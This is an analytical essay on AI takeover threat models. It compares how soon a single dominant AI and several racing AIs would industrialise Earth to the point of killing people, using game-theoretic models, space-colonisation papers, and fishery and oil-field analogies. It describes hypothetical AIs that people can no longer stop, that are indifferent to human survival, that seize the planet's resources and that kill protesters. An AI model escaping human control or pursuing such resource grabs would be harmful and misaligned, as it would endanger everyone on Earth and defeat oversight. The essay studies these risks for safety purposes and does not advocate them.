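# Would a single dominant AI delay transforming Earth longer than competing AIs would?

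## The question and the two cases compared

Transforming Earth means using its surface, energy flows or matter for industry on a scale that makes the planet uninhabitable for people. Several AI safety researchers argue that AIs in full control of the planet would do this sooner or later, mostly as a side effect of building things, unless they had a reason not to. The timing may depend on how many AIs there are. Competing AIs would fall behind their rivals if they waited, while a single AI that owned everything would have no rivals and could perhaps leave Earth for later. It could also start on Earth at once, because its factories would already be there.

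The comparison concerns AIs that can run mines, power stations and factories without human help and that people can no longer stop. It does not address whether anyone will build such AIs.

### A running example

Suppose four AIs of similar strength each control a quarter of the world's automated industry. Many resources outside that industry have no owner, including deserts, the ocean surface, asteroids and nearly all of the sun's light. These form a commons, a stock of resources that belongs to whoever takes it first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson made the same assumption about unsettled stars, where he thought nobody could enforce property rights.

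In the second case, one AI, the sole owner, holds all the industry the four held between them, and nobody else can take the deserts, the asteroids or the sunlight.

Both cases involve industrial expansion, meaning growth in which machines build more machines, so that capacity doubles at regular intervals. A shortage of human workers keeps factories from growing this way today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this shortage no longer limits growth once robots can do nearly all the work, including extracting materials, making parts, assembling more robots, and building new factories and power plants.

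Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy, or well under two years with construction delays included. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even months. They mention fruit flies, which can double their biomass in under a week, as a hint that machines might eventually go much faster. The running example uses one year, which applies to an economy that has already automated everything. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production from today's starting point to take several years.

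If one of the four AIs pauses for a year while the other three double their industry, its share of all industry falls from a quarter to a seventh, about 14%. If it then resumes and doubles at the same rate as the others, its share stays at a seventh. The sole owner would also end up a year behind where it would have been if it paused for that year, but it would still own all industry.

A race is a situation in which an AI that waits loses resources to rivals that do not. Several AIs are not necessarily in a race. If four AIs divided everything up under an agreement none of them could break, they would count as a sole owner, because none would lose anything to the others by waiting. A commenter on the AI safety researcher Soares's online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) made the related point that several AIs could agree to split the universe between them and leave humanity out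 of the negotiations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unified case a singleton, which *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level.

Two further assumptions help isolate the effect of ownership. The first is secure ownership, meaning that the owner expects to keep what it has however long it waits. A sole owner lacks this security if it fears that a rival will emerge later. The second is that the AIs are indifferent to human survival. An AI that valued human lives would have a separate reason to wait, and one that wanted people dead would have a separate reason to hurry, so either motive would obscure the effect of ownership.

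### Claiming, transforming and consuming

An AI that "waits" could be putting off claiming, transforming or consuming a resource. Claiming a resource means securing it so that nobody else can take it. Transforming it means reshaping it for use, for instance by covering a desert with solar panels. Consuming it means using up what it yields, such as by running computations on the electricity. An oil company does these at different times. It buys a lease, later drills the wells, and may take decades to pump the field dry.

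An AI can hurry to claim resources and still be patient about using them. Even without rivals, it has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. Soares points out that a faster start would let an AI reach more of them. A sole owner might therefore rush to claim the reachable universe (the galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach despite cosmic expansion) and then leave most of the stars there alone for a very long time. Writers on space settlement treat claiming and using resources as separate choices. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, discusses whether even a very aggressive expander would burn most of its resources along the way or leave significant amounts for later. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2014) modeled civilizations that can differ both in how they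 expand and in how they consume resources.

AIs racing to claim territory tend to transform it in the process, because where nobody enforces property rights, an AI claims a desert by building on it and defending what it has built. The AI can still delay consuming the resources there. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that even a moderately developed colony around a star can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so a secure colony need not use everything up at once.

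The danger to people on Earth comes mostly from transforming the planet, because mines, solar panels and reactors across the continents would harm them. Heat from any consumption on Earth would harm them too. Merely claiming territory such as the Sahara does no physical harm, and computation in another galaxy a billion years from now harms nobody alive today. An AI with a very low discount rate (the yearly rate at which an agent values later results less than earlier ones) might be in no hurry to consume, but it might still build early so that it could consume more in the end.

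### Delay, sparing and disassembly

Delaying the use of Earth, while still intending to use it, is different from sparing Earth, which means leaving it habitable for good. An argument that an AI loses very little by waiting is at most an argument for delay, since the AI still gets the planet in the end.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive, either in a shelter or as uploads (digital copies of their minds). According to the notes, the AI would have to give up more to preserve Earth than to keep people physically alive, and least to keep them as uploads. So even if an AI had to give up little to keep people alive, it might have to give up a lot to preserve Earth.

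The kind of use the AI postpones also matters. Surface use means covering land and sea with industry and releasing its heat. Disassembly means taking the planet apart for its matter, which is a much later and more demanding step. Discussions of AI takeover sometimes go directly to disassembly, which can make the danger look remote. An AI with no use for Earth's core for ten thousand years might still want the Sahara and the Pacific in its first decade, and people would die then.

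### How people would die without anyone intending it

Earth keeps a steady temperature by radiating away about as much energy as it absorbs from the sun. Industry powered by fusion, or by energy beamed down from collectors in space, would release extra heat, and the surface would warm until it radiated that heat away too. If industrial capacity doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, so heat that was negligible at first might not stay negligible for long.

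An AI could also cut off the sunlight. Soares imagines it surrounding the sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches most of the light, after which the biosphere freezes. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a climate wrecked by rapid industrialization was much more important and easier to believe. That seems right about the timing, since industry on the ground would start damaging the climate before an AI could build the enormous space industry needed for the shell.

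The simplest way AI could kill most people is by taking the land they need for food. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people by who, if anyone, intends to kill them. In the first category, unintentional omnicide, no person or machine intends this outcome. In the paper's illustrative story, robots take over nearly all work and become the main producers and consumers. Region by region, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and fewer and fewer people can compete for what is left. In some places, pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines builds up. People protest, but they have little economic or political power, and the machines kill some of the violent protesters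 as pests. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects.

This scenario could happen, but Critch and Tsimerman say that they do not regard it as inevitable. Owners replace wheat with panels because panels earn more, and an owner who kept growing wheat would earn less than its neighbours. A sole owner could cover the same fields and starve the same people, but it would need some other reason to do so this decade rather than later. The scenario therefore shows how surface use kills people in both cases, but the pressure that sets its timing comes from competition between AIs.

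### Where the question comes from

Hanson's 1998 paper, which gave the problem its usual name, describes competing colonists who rush outward and strip the easiest resources as they go. Earlier that year, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he had remarked that property rights would slow colonization if they affected it at all. His 2008 chapter contrasted uncoordinated colonists, who race, with a strong central government that lasts a million years and could keep colonization slow. The argument about AI and Earth took shape in the 2023 exchange under Soares's essay. Soares held that an indifferent AI could harvest both the sun's energy and the biosphere's. Christiano answered that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, and that the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover was conflict between powerful AIs, each needing to develop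 fast or grab resources to win. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, since he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, Christiano's main reason for expecting people to die mostly no longer applies, leaving the case of a single dominant AI.

### Two arguments

Argument A says that people gain time under a sole owner. The title after each premise names the later section that deals with it.

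1. In a race, an AI that holds back from using Earth loses resources for good, so Earth goes early. (*Why AIs in a race cannot afford to wait*; *Whether rival AIs could agree to slow down*)
2. A sole owner with secure ownership loses nothing to rivals by holding back. (*Reasons a sole owner might still hurry*)
3. Its other losses from holding back are tiny. (*What waiting costs a sole owner*)
4. An owner that loses almost nothing by leaving Earth until later will leave it until later. (*What a sole owner takes into account and what it ignores*)
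5. So people get time that a race would not give them, enough to matter. (*How much time a delay would give people on Earth*)

The fourth premise looks the weakest. An indifferent AI gains nothing from keeping people alive, so even a tiny loss from doing so outweighs the benefit. Hanson's argument that colonization would stay slow under a central government has the same gap, because it depends on the colonists wanting it slow. Redwood Research thinks an extremely small motivation to keep people alive could be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most of them, and lists a race between AIs that fail to coordinate as one of the exceptions. This supports the contrast between the two cases for AIs that care slightly, but argument A still needs another reason why AIs that don't care at all would leave Earth until later.

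Argument B says that Earth goes first whoever owns it.

1. AI industry starts out on Earth, under one owner or many. (*Whether Earth would be used first because it is nearest*)
2. The quickest way to grow from there is to use the nearest energy and matter, which means Earth's surface. (the same section)
3. That growth makes the surface unlivable before the industry can do without it. (the same section)
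4. A sole owner has reasons to grow early even without rivals. (*Reasons a sole owner might still hurry*)
5. So Earth goes early in both cases, and ownership hardly changes the date.

Much of B depends on the quantities in its third premise. If an AI needs only a few doublings on the ground before it can move its growth into space, Earth might be damaged but remain habitable. The fourth premise is easy to overlook because "first" describes an order, not a date. An owner that built nothing new for a thousand years and then began with the Sahara would still have used Earth first.

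## Why AIs in a race cannot afford to wait

Argument A starts from the claim that an AI in a race permanently loses resources if it holds back from using Earth. Christiano's case for this claim, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, has four steps.

1. An AI that develops as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat and kill many people along the way, so keeping Earth livable means developing more slowly.
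2. If all the AIs went a couple of days faster, they would hardly have any more resources between them in the long run.
3. If one AI goes a couple of days faster than the others, it can end up with a much larger share of the total.
4. So AIs in conflict with each other hurry, and people die, although the AIs as a group gain almost nothing by hurrying.

The second step holds because very little disappears in a couple of days. The sun will still be shining, and nearly all the galaxies now in reach will still be in reach. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Christiano wrote with war in mind. He thought the same reasoning covered some of the killing that might happen during a takeover, since something that matters little to AIs in general can be crucial to one fighting an equal.

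The argument also works without a war, because two peaceful AIs still compete if both are claiming the same unowned deserts and asteroids. The peaceful case is easier to quantify.

### What a pause costs

Take two AIs with equal amounts of industry and the same doubling time, T. One of them stops building for a time d while the other carries on. By the time the first AI resumes, its rival has grown by a factor of 2^(d/T). Both then grow at the same rate, so the gap never closes, and the AI that paused is left with this share of all industry:

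share = 1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

When three of four AIs keep building, the denominator becomes 1 + 3 × 2^(d/T), which gives the one-seventh in the running example. The results for two AIs are as follows.

| Length of pause | Share left if industry doubles every year | Share left if industry doubles every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two days | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| One month | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| One year | 33.3% | 0.02% |

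The first row casts doubt on Christiano's third step. If industry doubles every year, a couple of days' delay reduces an AI's share by about a tenth of a percentage point, so avoiding that delay would not give it "a much larger share". For two days to matter that much, either industry must double every few days or something must turn a small lead into a large one. War could do that, because a side with slightly more resources can win and take everything.

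The relevant pause may be longer than a couple of days, though. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. If industry doubles yearly, a one-month pause lowers the AI's share of it by 1.4 percentage points, which may still be an enormous loss. *Space races* estimates that the reachable universe contains about 10^22 stars. If the AIs' shares of industry became their shares of those stars, an AI that paused for a month to keep Earth livable would give up more than 10^20 of them.

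### What happens if both AIs hurry

The two AIs each end up with half whether neither pauses or both pause for the same month. Either can get more only by building while the other waits, and each will prevent that if it can. So both build, and people lose Earth even though the AIs' shares are the same as if both had paused.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* gives a general version of this symmetry. In its example, an AI with bad aims controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. By the same reasoning, an AI can keep its half by copying whatever its equal rival does. But an AI that wants Earth to stay habitable can't copy a rival that is paving it over without giving up that goal.

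AIs that are completely indifferent to Earth don't face a dilemma, because they are no worse off when both hurry. The race makes more difference if the AIs care a little. Redwood Research thinks an AI's very slight wish to keep people alive could save most of them. One exception it makes is an uncoordinated race in which keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

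Suppose an AI values human survival as much as one millionth of everything there is to own. If it were the sole owner, it would wait a month for humans' sake, provided Redwood Research is right that it would lose less than a billionth by waiting. In a race against an equal, with industry doubling every year, it would lose 1.4% of everything by waiting the same month, roughly 14,000 times the value it places on human survival. Even a one-hour pause would lose it about 0.002%, or 20 times that value. So an AI in a race would have to value human survival far more for this to make any difference to what it does.

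An AI that waited probably couldn't protect even its own half of the planet, because its rival's factories would go on heating the other half and the atmosphere would carry the heat across. Redwood Research also points out that a fast expansion needs only some of the AIs to want one, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. It puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at perhaps 85%. If four AIs each had that chance independently, the chance that all four had the motivation would be only about 52%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since developers may train their AIs in similar ways. The real figure would then lie between 52% and 85%, so restraint would still be less likely with four AIs than with one.

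Some ways of keeping people alive would slow an AI down much less than leaving Earth alone would. An AI that could shelter a few million people without slowing its factories at all might do so even in the middle of a race. The race is therefore a greater threat to Earth's habitability than to the survival of at least some people.

### Whether an early lead lasts

The formula gives shares of industry, but an AI ultimately wants resources. A lead in industry turns into a lasting lead in resources only if there is a commons, such as deserts and asteroids, to claim while the lead exists. If the AIs had already divided up all the land and sunlight, one that paused for a month would finish filling its own territory a month late. But if each AI claims the commons in proportion to its industry, one that paused for a month will have 48.6% of the commons when the last of it is claimed. After that the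 split doesn't change, provided that each AI can defend what it holds.

The lead might also grow. The table assumes that both AIs always have the same doubling time, but a larger economy might find ways to double faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers this possibility for countries after AI has taken over human work. If growth keeps accelerating, a country with an initial lead pulls further ahead and eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought finds one objection fairly convincing: countries that have fallen behind could keep up by copying the leader's technology. An AI that paused for a month could perhaps copy its rival's designs too, but it would still have lost the asteroids its rival took in the meantime.

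In a race for sunlight, a head start could quickly become expensive to make up. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, describes rivals who build solar collectors in orbit around the sun and use the power to mine asteroids for material to build more. After four years, the first mover would have about 80 times the collecting area it launched with. If it had spent $500 million to get started, a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A rival that spent only $500 million would begin with about 1% of the total collecting area.

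These figures come from a model of how long the collectors take to build. When a reader questioned the construction times, the essay's author called them a subjective opinion. The reader thought industry could double much faster than the model assumes. In that case, the reader argued, a one-year gap would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would allow one. The reader compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

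The essay also gives a reason to doubt that early shares of sunlight would last. An AI can shade its rival's collectors by building its own closer to the sun, and the rival can then do the same. This weakens the premise that an AI's losses from waiting are permanent. It doesn't make waiting any safer, since an AI that had paused would also be slower to reach the inner orbits.

If leads keep growing, the race ends, which is a different problem for Christiano's argument. Once one AI is far enough ahead to take everything, which Soares expected to happen quickly, it is or soon will be the sole owner. The harm a race does to Earth then depends partly on how long it lasts. If industry doubles every year, a six-month race leaves the world with about 40% more industry than it began with, while a ten-year race leaves it with about a thousand times more. War between the AIs could kill a great many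 people in either case, but the race can wreck Earth through industrial expansion only if the AIs stay closely matched for several doublings.

### Hanson's frontier

Even if AIs all prefer a slower pace, they may not be able to keep to it, at least over very long periods. Hanson's 1998 paper on burning the cosmic commons gives one reason to think so. In Hanson's model, colonists travel between stars in "seeds", spacecraft carrying what they need to start a new colony. The first seed to reach a star gets it. The colony there grows for a while and then launches N seeds of its own. Dust or breakdowns destroy most of them on the way. On average, only one in every A survives the trip, so each colony has an average of N/A successors.

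Suppose that N/A is greater than one for the colonies at the very front. Some of them could launch their seeds a little sooner, or aim at stars a little farther away, and still more than replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would repeat until colonies could not launch any sooner or aim any farther and still replace themselves. At a stable front N/A equals one, so however many seeds a colony launches, on average just one survives to found another colony. Colonists who rested, or spent some of their resources on anything other than expansion, would be behind the front, looking for stars that nobody has taken yet.

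The model requires colonists who differ enough in what they want, are free to act on it, and keep going for enough generations. None of them has to be greedy at the start. Hanson adds in his 2008 chapter that the winners of each stage of the race start the next one with an advantage. Colonies at the front grow as fast as they can and neglect the long-term consequences for the star they are using, because their seeds will have left before those consequences arrive. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, and he did not present this as everyone's likely future.

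The model applies less to the first few years on Earth, when selection has had no generations to act on. If four AIs hurry in those years, they do so because they foresee what they would lose by waiting. A milder kind of selection could still operate on Earth. Suppose one of two equal AIs leaves farmland alone and therefore takes 5% longer than its rival to double its industry. If the rival doubles every year, the gentler AI has 34% of all industry after twenty years instead of half. Its share keeps falling as long as the difference lasts, so a permanently slower pace is worse for it than a single pause.

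### When the larger side takes everything

In the cases discussed so far, an AI that falls slightly behind ends up with a slightly smaller share. In *Space races*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg found that the loser might get nothing. He considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time to claim the surrounding universe, one with more resources than the other. The richer group can send a probe of the same mass to every destination the poorer group has chosen and use its remaining resources to make its probes faster, so it arrives first at every destination.

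His equations show how much a small lead could matter. If a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Suppose one group paused for a month while industry was doubling yearly, leaving its rival with 5.9% more mass to use. If the group that paused turns a quarter of its mass into probes, they travel at 96.8% of the speed of light, while its rival can launch the same number at 97.2%. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the rival's probes arrive about 3.7 million years earlier.

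In Sandberg's simplest case, an AI that pauses for even two days could lose every star outside its home system to a rival, because any lead is enough. Christiano's third step depends on a short delay causing this sort of outsized loss.

A small lead wouldn't always be decisive, because the simplest case leaves out complications that Sandberg pointed out. The poorer group could give up on most destinations and send a few very fast probes to the best ones. The richer group would lose those stars unless it noticed and did the same. Collisions with interstellar dust also limit how fast a probe can go, and once both groups reach that limit, having more energy no longer helps. Who gets a given star then depends on luck, and both sides may launch risky probes in the hope that one gets through. Sandberg also assumed that nobody can take a star from its owner, reasoning that the owner could destroy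 the resources before an invader could use them. Without that assumption, arriving first would be worth less.

Sandberg did find one case in which a competitor should wait. A probe that leaves a year late still arrives first if it is fast enough, and over a billion light years it only has to be faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. A group that expects its engines to improve by that much in a year should therefore delay its launch by a year. He thought that rational competitors might wait until their technology could improve no further, although a weaker group would do better to launch early and in secret.

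The group delays only its launch, which doesn't necessarily protect Earth. During that year its laboratories and factories keep working, and the bigger they are, the faster its probes will be when they leave. An AI could wait a thousand years to launch its first probe and cover Earth with industry in the meantime.

### How much a race would burn

Racing colonists could use up only a tiny fraction of what they found, although the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests they would use up most of it. Hanson's two papers don't estimate the fraction. Its size is still unsettled, and much of the disagreement is about relativity.

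The energy a probe needs grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 6 times the energy contained in its mass at 99% of light speed, 21 times at 99.9%, and 70 times at 99.99%. One view is that this makes the race ruinous, because an AI that wants to beat its rival to a star has to use more energy than the rival, the rival responds, and both end up turning nearly everything they have into propulsion.

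When the first probe to arrive gets the star, arriving a day early is as good as arriving a million years early, so a small gain in speed can be worth a great deal. Extra speed soon saves little time. Over a billion light years, going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed saves about nine million years, and going on to 99.99% saves less than one million more. This is a good reason for an AI without a rival to put few resources into speed, but a weaker reason to expect the same of AIs in a race. The limit set by dust is a stronger reason to expect a race to use few resources, since an AI would gain nothing from a speed that destroyed its probe.

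Rivals that could go no faster might still spend more to outnumber each other. Suppose two AIs each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they will split in proportion to what each spends on the contest. If the first spends a and its rival spends b, the first ends up with 1/2 − a + a/(a + b) galaxies. Each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if neither had spent anything. A sole owner would have kept the half-galaxy they spent.

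That model assumes that sending more ships always wins more territory, however many a rival has sent. Sandberg doubted that using resources on this scale would usually make sense. He concluded that the expansion would need very little energy compared with what it reached, except where competitors at the speed limit launched huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of a large gain. He also noted that if journeys are long enough, the whole expansion takes only a few generations, so Hanson's selection has fewer generations in which to act. A race seems more likely than not to leave most of the universe unburned, but these are simple models of technology that nobody has built.

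### Racing first and enjoying the results later

The frontier is finite, because the expansion of the universe puts everything more than about 15 billion light years away out of reach. This weakens the selection for fast expansion that Hanson describes. An AI with plans for its resources can expand as fast as its most reckless rival until nothing is left to claim, and only then start using its stars for whatever it values.

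Instructions to be patient would add very little to a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, then after ten billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a distance light covers in about four days. Random variation in the journeys would matter far more, so the patient AI would still win about half the stars. In an endless universe, though, the same handicap would eventually leave it with almost nothing. Its plans are also unlikely to change along the way, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors much more reliably than living things can correct errors in their genes. Hanson himself conceded that colonists could stay competitive for a long time while setting aside a tiny fraction of their resources for those who stay behind.

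If this is right, a race need not reduce the far future's value by much. But that doesn't help people on Earth, because a patient AI behaves exactly like a reckless one until the race is over. Both build as fast as they can from the first day, when their factories are on Earth. The patient AI can't slow down without falling behind until billions of years later.

Earth would not be safe even if a race wasted only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Earth has about three millionths of the sun's mass and receives about half a billionth of its light. AIs could waste less than a billionth of the sun's light in their race and still take all the light that falls on Earth.

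Early in the race, competing AIs may also stay in the solar system for some time. In two versions of his model, Hanson found that colonists should not launch seeds until growth at home has started to slow. AIs that start on Earth would therefore compete for the solar system's resources first, while people still live on Earth.

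## Whether rival AIs could agree to slow down

A race could end without a winner if the AIs no longer lost out by waiting. Rival AIs might come to respect each other's claims, so that an AI kept its asteroid even if it had built nothing there. They might negotiate a split of everything still unclaimed. They might also merge by building a joint successor that pursued a mixture of their goals and giving it their factories. If the arrangement lasted, the AIs would count as a sole owner.

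In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi adds that rivals might not need an agreement to slow down. If territory is much easier to defend than to take, each party can ignore its competitors. Assadi suggests the example of the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering as long as farming societies had no ships that could reach them. But strong defences only protect what an AI already holds. While deserts and asteroids remain unclaimed, an AI that waits will lose them to its rivals, even if its defences are perfect.

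People have sometimes shared a commons without a government to enforce the rules. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, spaced so that boats didn't interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Anyone who took a neighbour's spot could gain a good day's catch, but would risk an arrangement worth far more over the years.

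### When restraint pays

Suppose two AIs draw on the same resource year after year. If both hold back, each gets c a year. An AI that grabs while the other holds back gets a larger amount, g, for that year. The other then stops holding back too, and from then on each gets only p a year, which is less than c. Let δ be the value an AI places on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Restraint pays if

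g − c ≤ (c − p) × δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the extra gain from grabbing now, and the right side is the discounted loss of all later cooperation. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ (g − c) / (g − p). With c = 3, g = 5 and p = 1, restraint is worthwhile for any AI that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's.

More players make cooperation harder, because each gets a smaller share of what it yields while the reward for grabbing may stay the same. Poor monitoring also makes it harder. If a cheater goes unnoticed for k years, δ^k must reach the threshold. In the table, the total yield stays at 6 when everyone holds back and 2 when everyone grabs, and a lone cheater takes 5 a year.

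| Number of AIs | Years before the others notice cheating | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.991 |

An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year has a discount factor (δ) of about 0.990, so it would keep to the agreement in every case except the last. Patient AIs therefore seem well suited to cooperation.

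That conclusion fits a fishery better than a race between growing industries. A fisher who cheats gets a bigger catch for a while, but an AI that cheats may keep its head start forever. Suppose two equal AIs agree to stop building, and one secretly builds for a month before the other notices and resumes. If industry doubles every year, the cheater ends up with 51.4% of it. The cheater still comes out ahead unless the renewed race wastes more than about 2.8% of everything. If racing wastes as little as Sandberg estimated, threatening to resume the race wouldn't deter cheating. Patience doesn't help, because a patient AI also gives more weight to a permanent gain.

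The AIs would need a harsher penalty, such as seizing whatever the cheater had built. But fast growth might leave the others too weak to impose it. If industry doubles every month, an AI that builds unnoticed for half a year will have 64 times as much industry as its honest rival.

Unclaimed resources also run out eventually. An AI that expects the last asteroid to be claimed in ten years has little reason to keep an agreement in the tenth year, and rivals that foresee this have a reason to cheat in the ninth. They might still cooperate to protect something that continues afterwards, such as trade or peace.

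### Promises from a growing rival

AIs that agree about everything now may still be unable to rely on each other later. Assadi describes two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

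This commitment problem gets worse when one side is growing faster. Suppose two AIs have equal shares of industry now, but both expect one of them to have two-thirds of it in a year. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of industry. The slower AI can expect 45% of everything if it fights now, which is half of the remaining 90%. If it waits a year, it can expect only 30% from fighting, so it would have to accept any offer above that. The faster AI can promise to keep the split even, but next year it will have no reason to do so. So the slower AI attacks now, although a lasting even split would have left both better off.

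The First World War may fit this pattern. On one account, mentioned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), Germany's concern about Russia's growing power was a major cause of the war, and Russia had no credible way to promise not to expand its influence.

Assadi discusses some ways to make promises binding. The parties could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if they cheated. But four AIs that controlled all industry between them might struggle to find a neutral party to hold the assets. They could instead build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce the agreement whatever their makers later wanted. Each AI would have to check that the others hadn't sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult that can be. Contestants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert judges but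 would pass fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed during an inspection, which let an object with very little fissile material count as a weapon.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid these difficulties by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because AIs that resemble today's neural networks may be no better at reading or rewriting themselves than people are at doing so with their own brains. They might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, since an AI that others can trust gets better deals, but the race could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

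Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. It might commit to fighting unless it gets nine-tenths of the asteroids. If two AIs make that commitment before either learns of the other's, they will fight even though neither wanted to.

A completed merger would leave no separate parties to break their promises, but during the handover, the AI that gave up its factories first would depend on the other to follow. They could reduce this risk by handing over a little at a time. Assadi also considers whether different parties' goals might converge on their own, because better research settles their factual disagreements or because careful reflection leads them to the same values. Convergence would help only if the shared goal didn't make them compete. Two AIs that each wanted to make as many copies of itself as possible would have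 very similar values but would still compete for the same asteroids.

### Secure shares in fisheries

US fisheries show what can happen when an outside authority makes claims secure. Regulators often limit only the total catch, so each boat tries to catch its fish before the others do. Under a system called catch shares, each fisher or small group has a right to a fixed part of that total and can take it at any time during the season.

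In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether catch shares remove the hurry to fish. They matched 39 fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not. The comparison covered every US catch-share fishery with monthly data, according to Birkenbach's explanation for NOAA Sea Grant, a US government marine research programme. The researchers compared how the spread of the catch over time changed within each pair and found that catch shares slowed the race on average.

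In a few fisheries the season became significantly shorter instead. *Slowing the race to fish*, a commentary on the study by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, reports that these were mostly lower-value catches in fisheries with several species. Fishers who no longer had to rush for the valuable species may have rearranged their year and caught the cheaper ones in a shorter period. An agreement about asteroids might likewise lead AIs to start using the Sahara sooner.

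The commentary also warns that limiting the total catch without dividing it up can make racing worse. A treaty that capped total industry on Earth without assigning each AI a share might have the same effect, since each AI would hurry to build before the others used up the allowance.

There are two reasons not to expect as much from AIs. First, catch shares depend on a government that can punish people who take too much, and AIs with nobody above them would have to punish each other. Second, dividing the catch removes the hurry, but the limit on the total catch is what leaves fish in the sea. If AIs divided Earth between them without limiting what each could do with its part, they might have less reason to hurry, but they could still transform all of it.

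### Why oil firms kept racing

American oil firms had to negotiate their own shares, and they often failed. Oil flows underground, and US law gave it to whoever pumped it out, so firms on neighbouring leases drilled too many wells and pumped too fast. This used up the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface and trapped much of the oil for good. Under the remedy, called unitization, one firm ran the whole field and all the firms shared the net revenue. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil from some fields as unrestrained pumping.

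*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compares three states from 1948 to 1975. By 1975 the states differed widely.

| State | How firms reached agreement | Share of 1975 output from fully unitized fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | The government encouraged them to agree before anyone had found oil | 82% |
| Oklahoma | Firms with 63% of the acreage could compel the rest, but only after developing the field | 38% |
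| Texas | Every firm had to agree, again only after developing the field | 20% |

Libecap and Wiggins estimated that federal policy put Wyoming 59 percentage points ahead of Texas in 1975, after allowing for the fields' size and depletion. Three states are a small sample, and they could differ in other ways. But on older federal fields, where firms had drilled before negotiating, the talks dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas. This suggests that the timing of the talks mattered more than anything peculiar to Wyoming.

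Before drilling, nobody knows who has the good leases, so the firms can divide the revenue by acreage. Afterwards, each firm knows more about its own lease than the others do and has a reason to exaggerate its value. The firms also have to fix their shares permanently, because once one operator runs the field, nobody can tell which lease a barrel would have come from. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. A companion paper, *Oil field unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap, 1985), also attributes the failures to agree to imperfect information.

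Small firms with very productive leases had the strongest reasons to hold out. Agreements that worked around them were expensive. On the Slaughter field, also in Texas, firms set up 28 separate areas instead of one and drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to keep oil from moving between areas. The wells cost about $156 million and weren't needed for production.

AIs dividing up the solar system would face some of the same obstacles. Each would know more than its rivals about its own designs and how fast it could grow, and each would be bargaining over a share it might hold forever. They would also have less time. If industry doubled every year, it would grow about 500-fold during nine years of talks. Oil firms usually reached voluntary agreements late in a field's life, when they faced less uncertainty but also had less to gain from cooperating. AIs that settled equally late might already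 have covered most of Earth's surface with industry.

Talks would probably go best before any AI knew which of them would grow fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. The same may be true of agreements between AIs.

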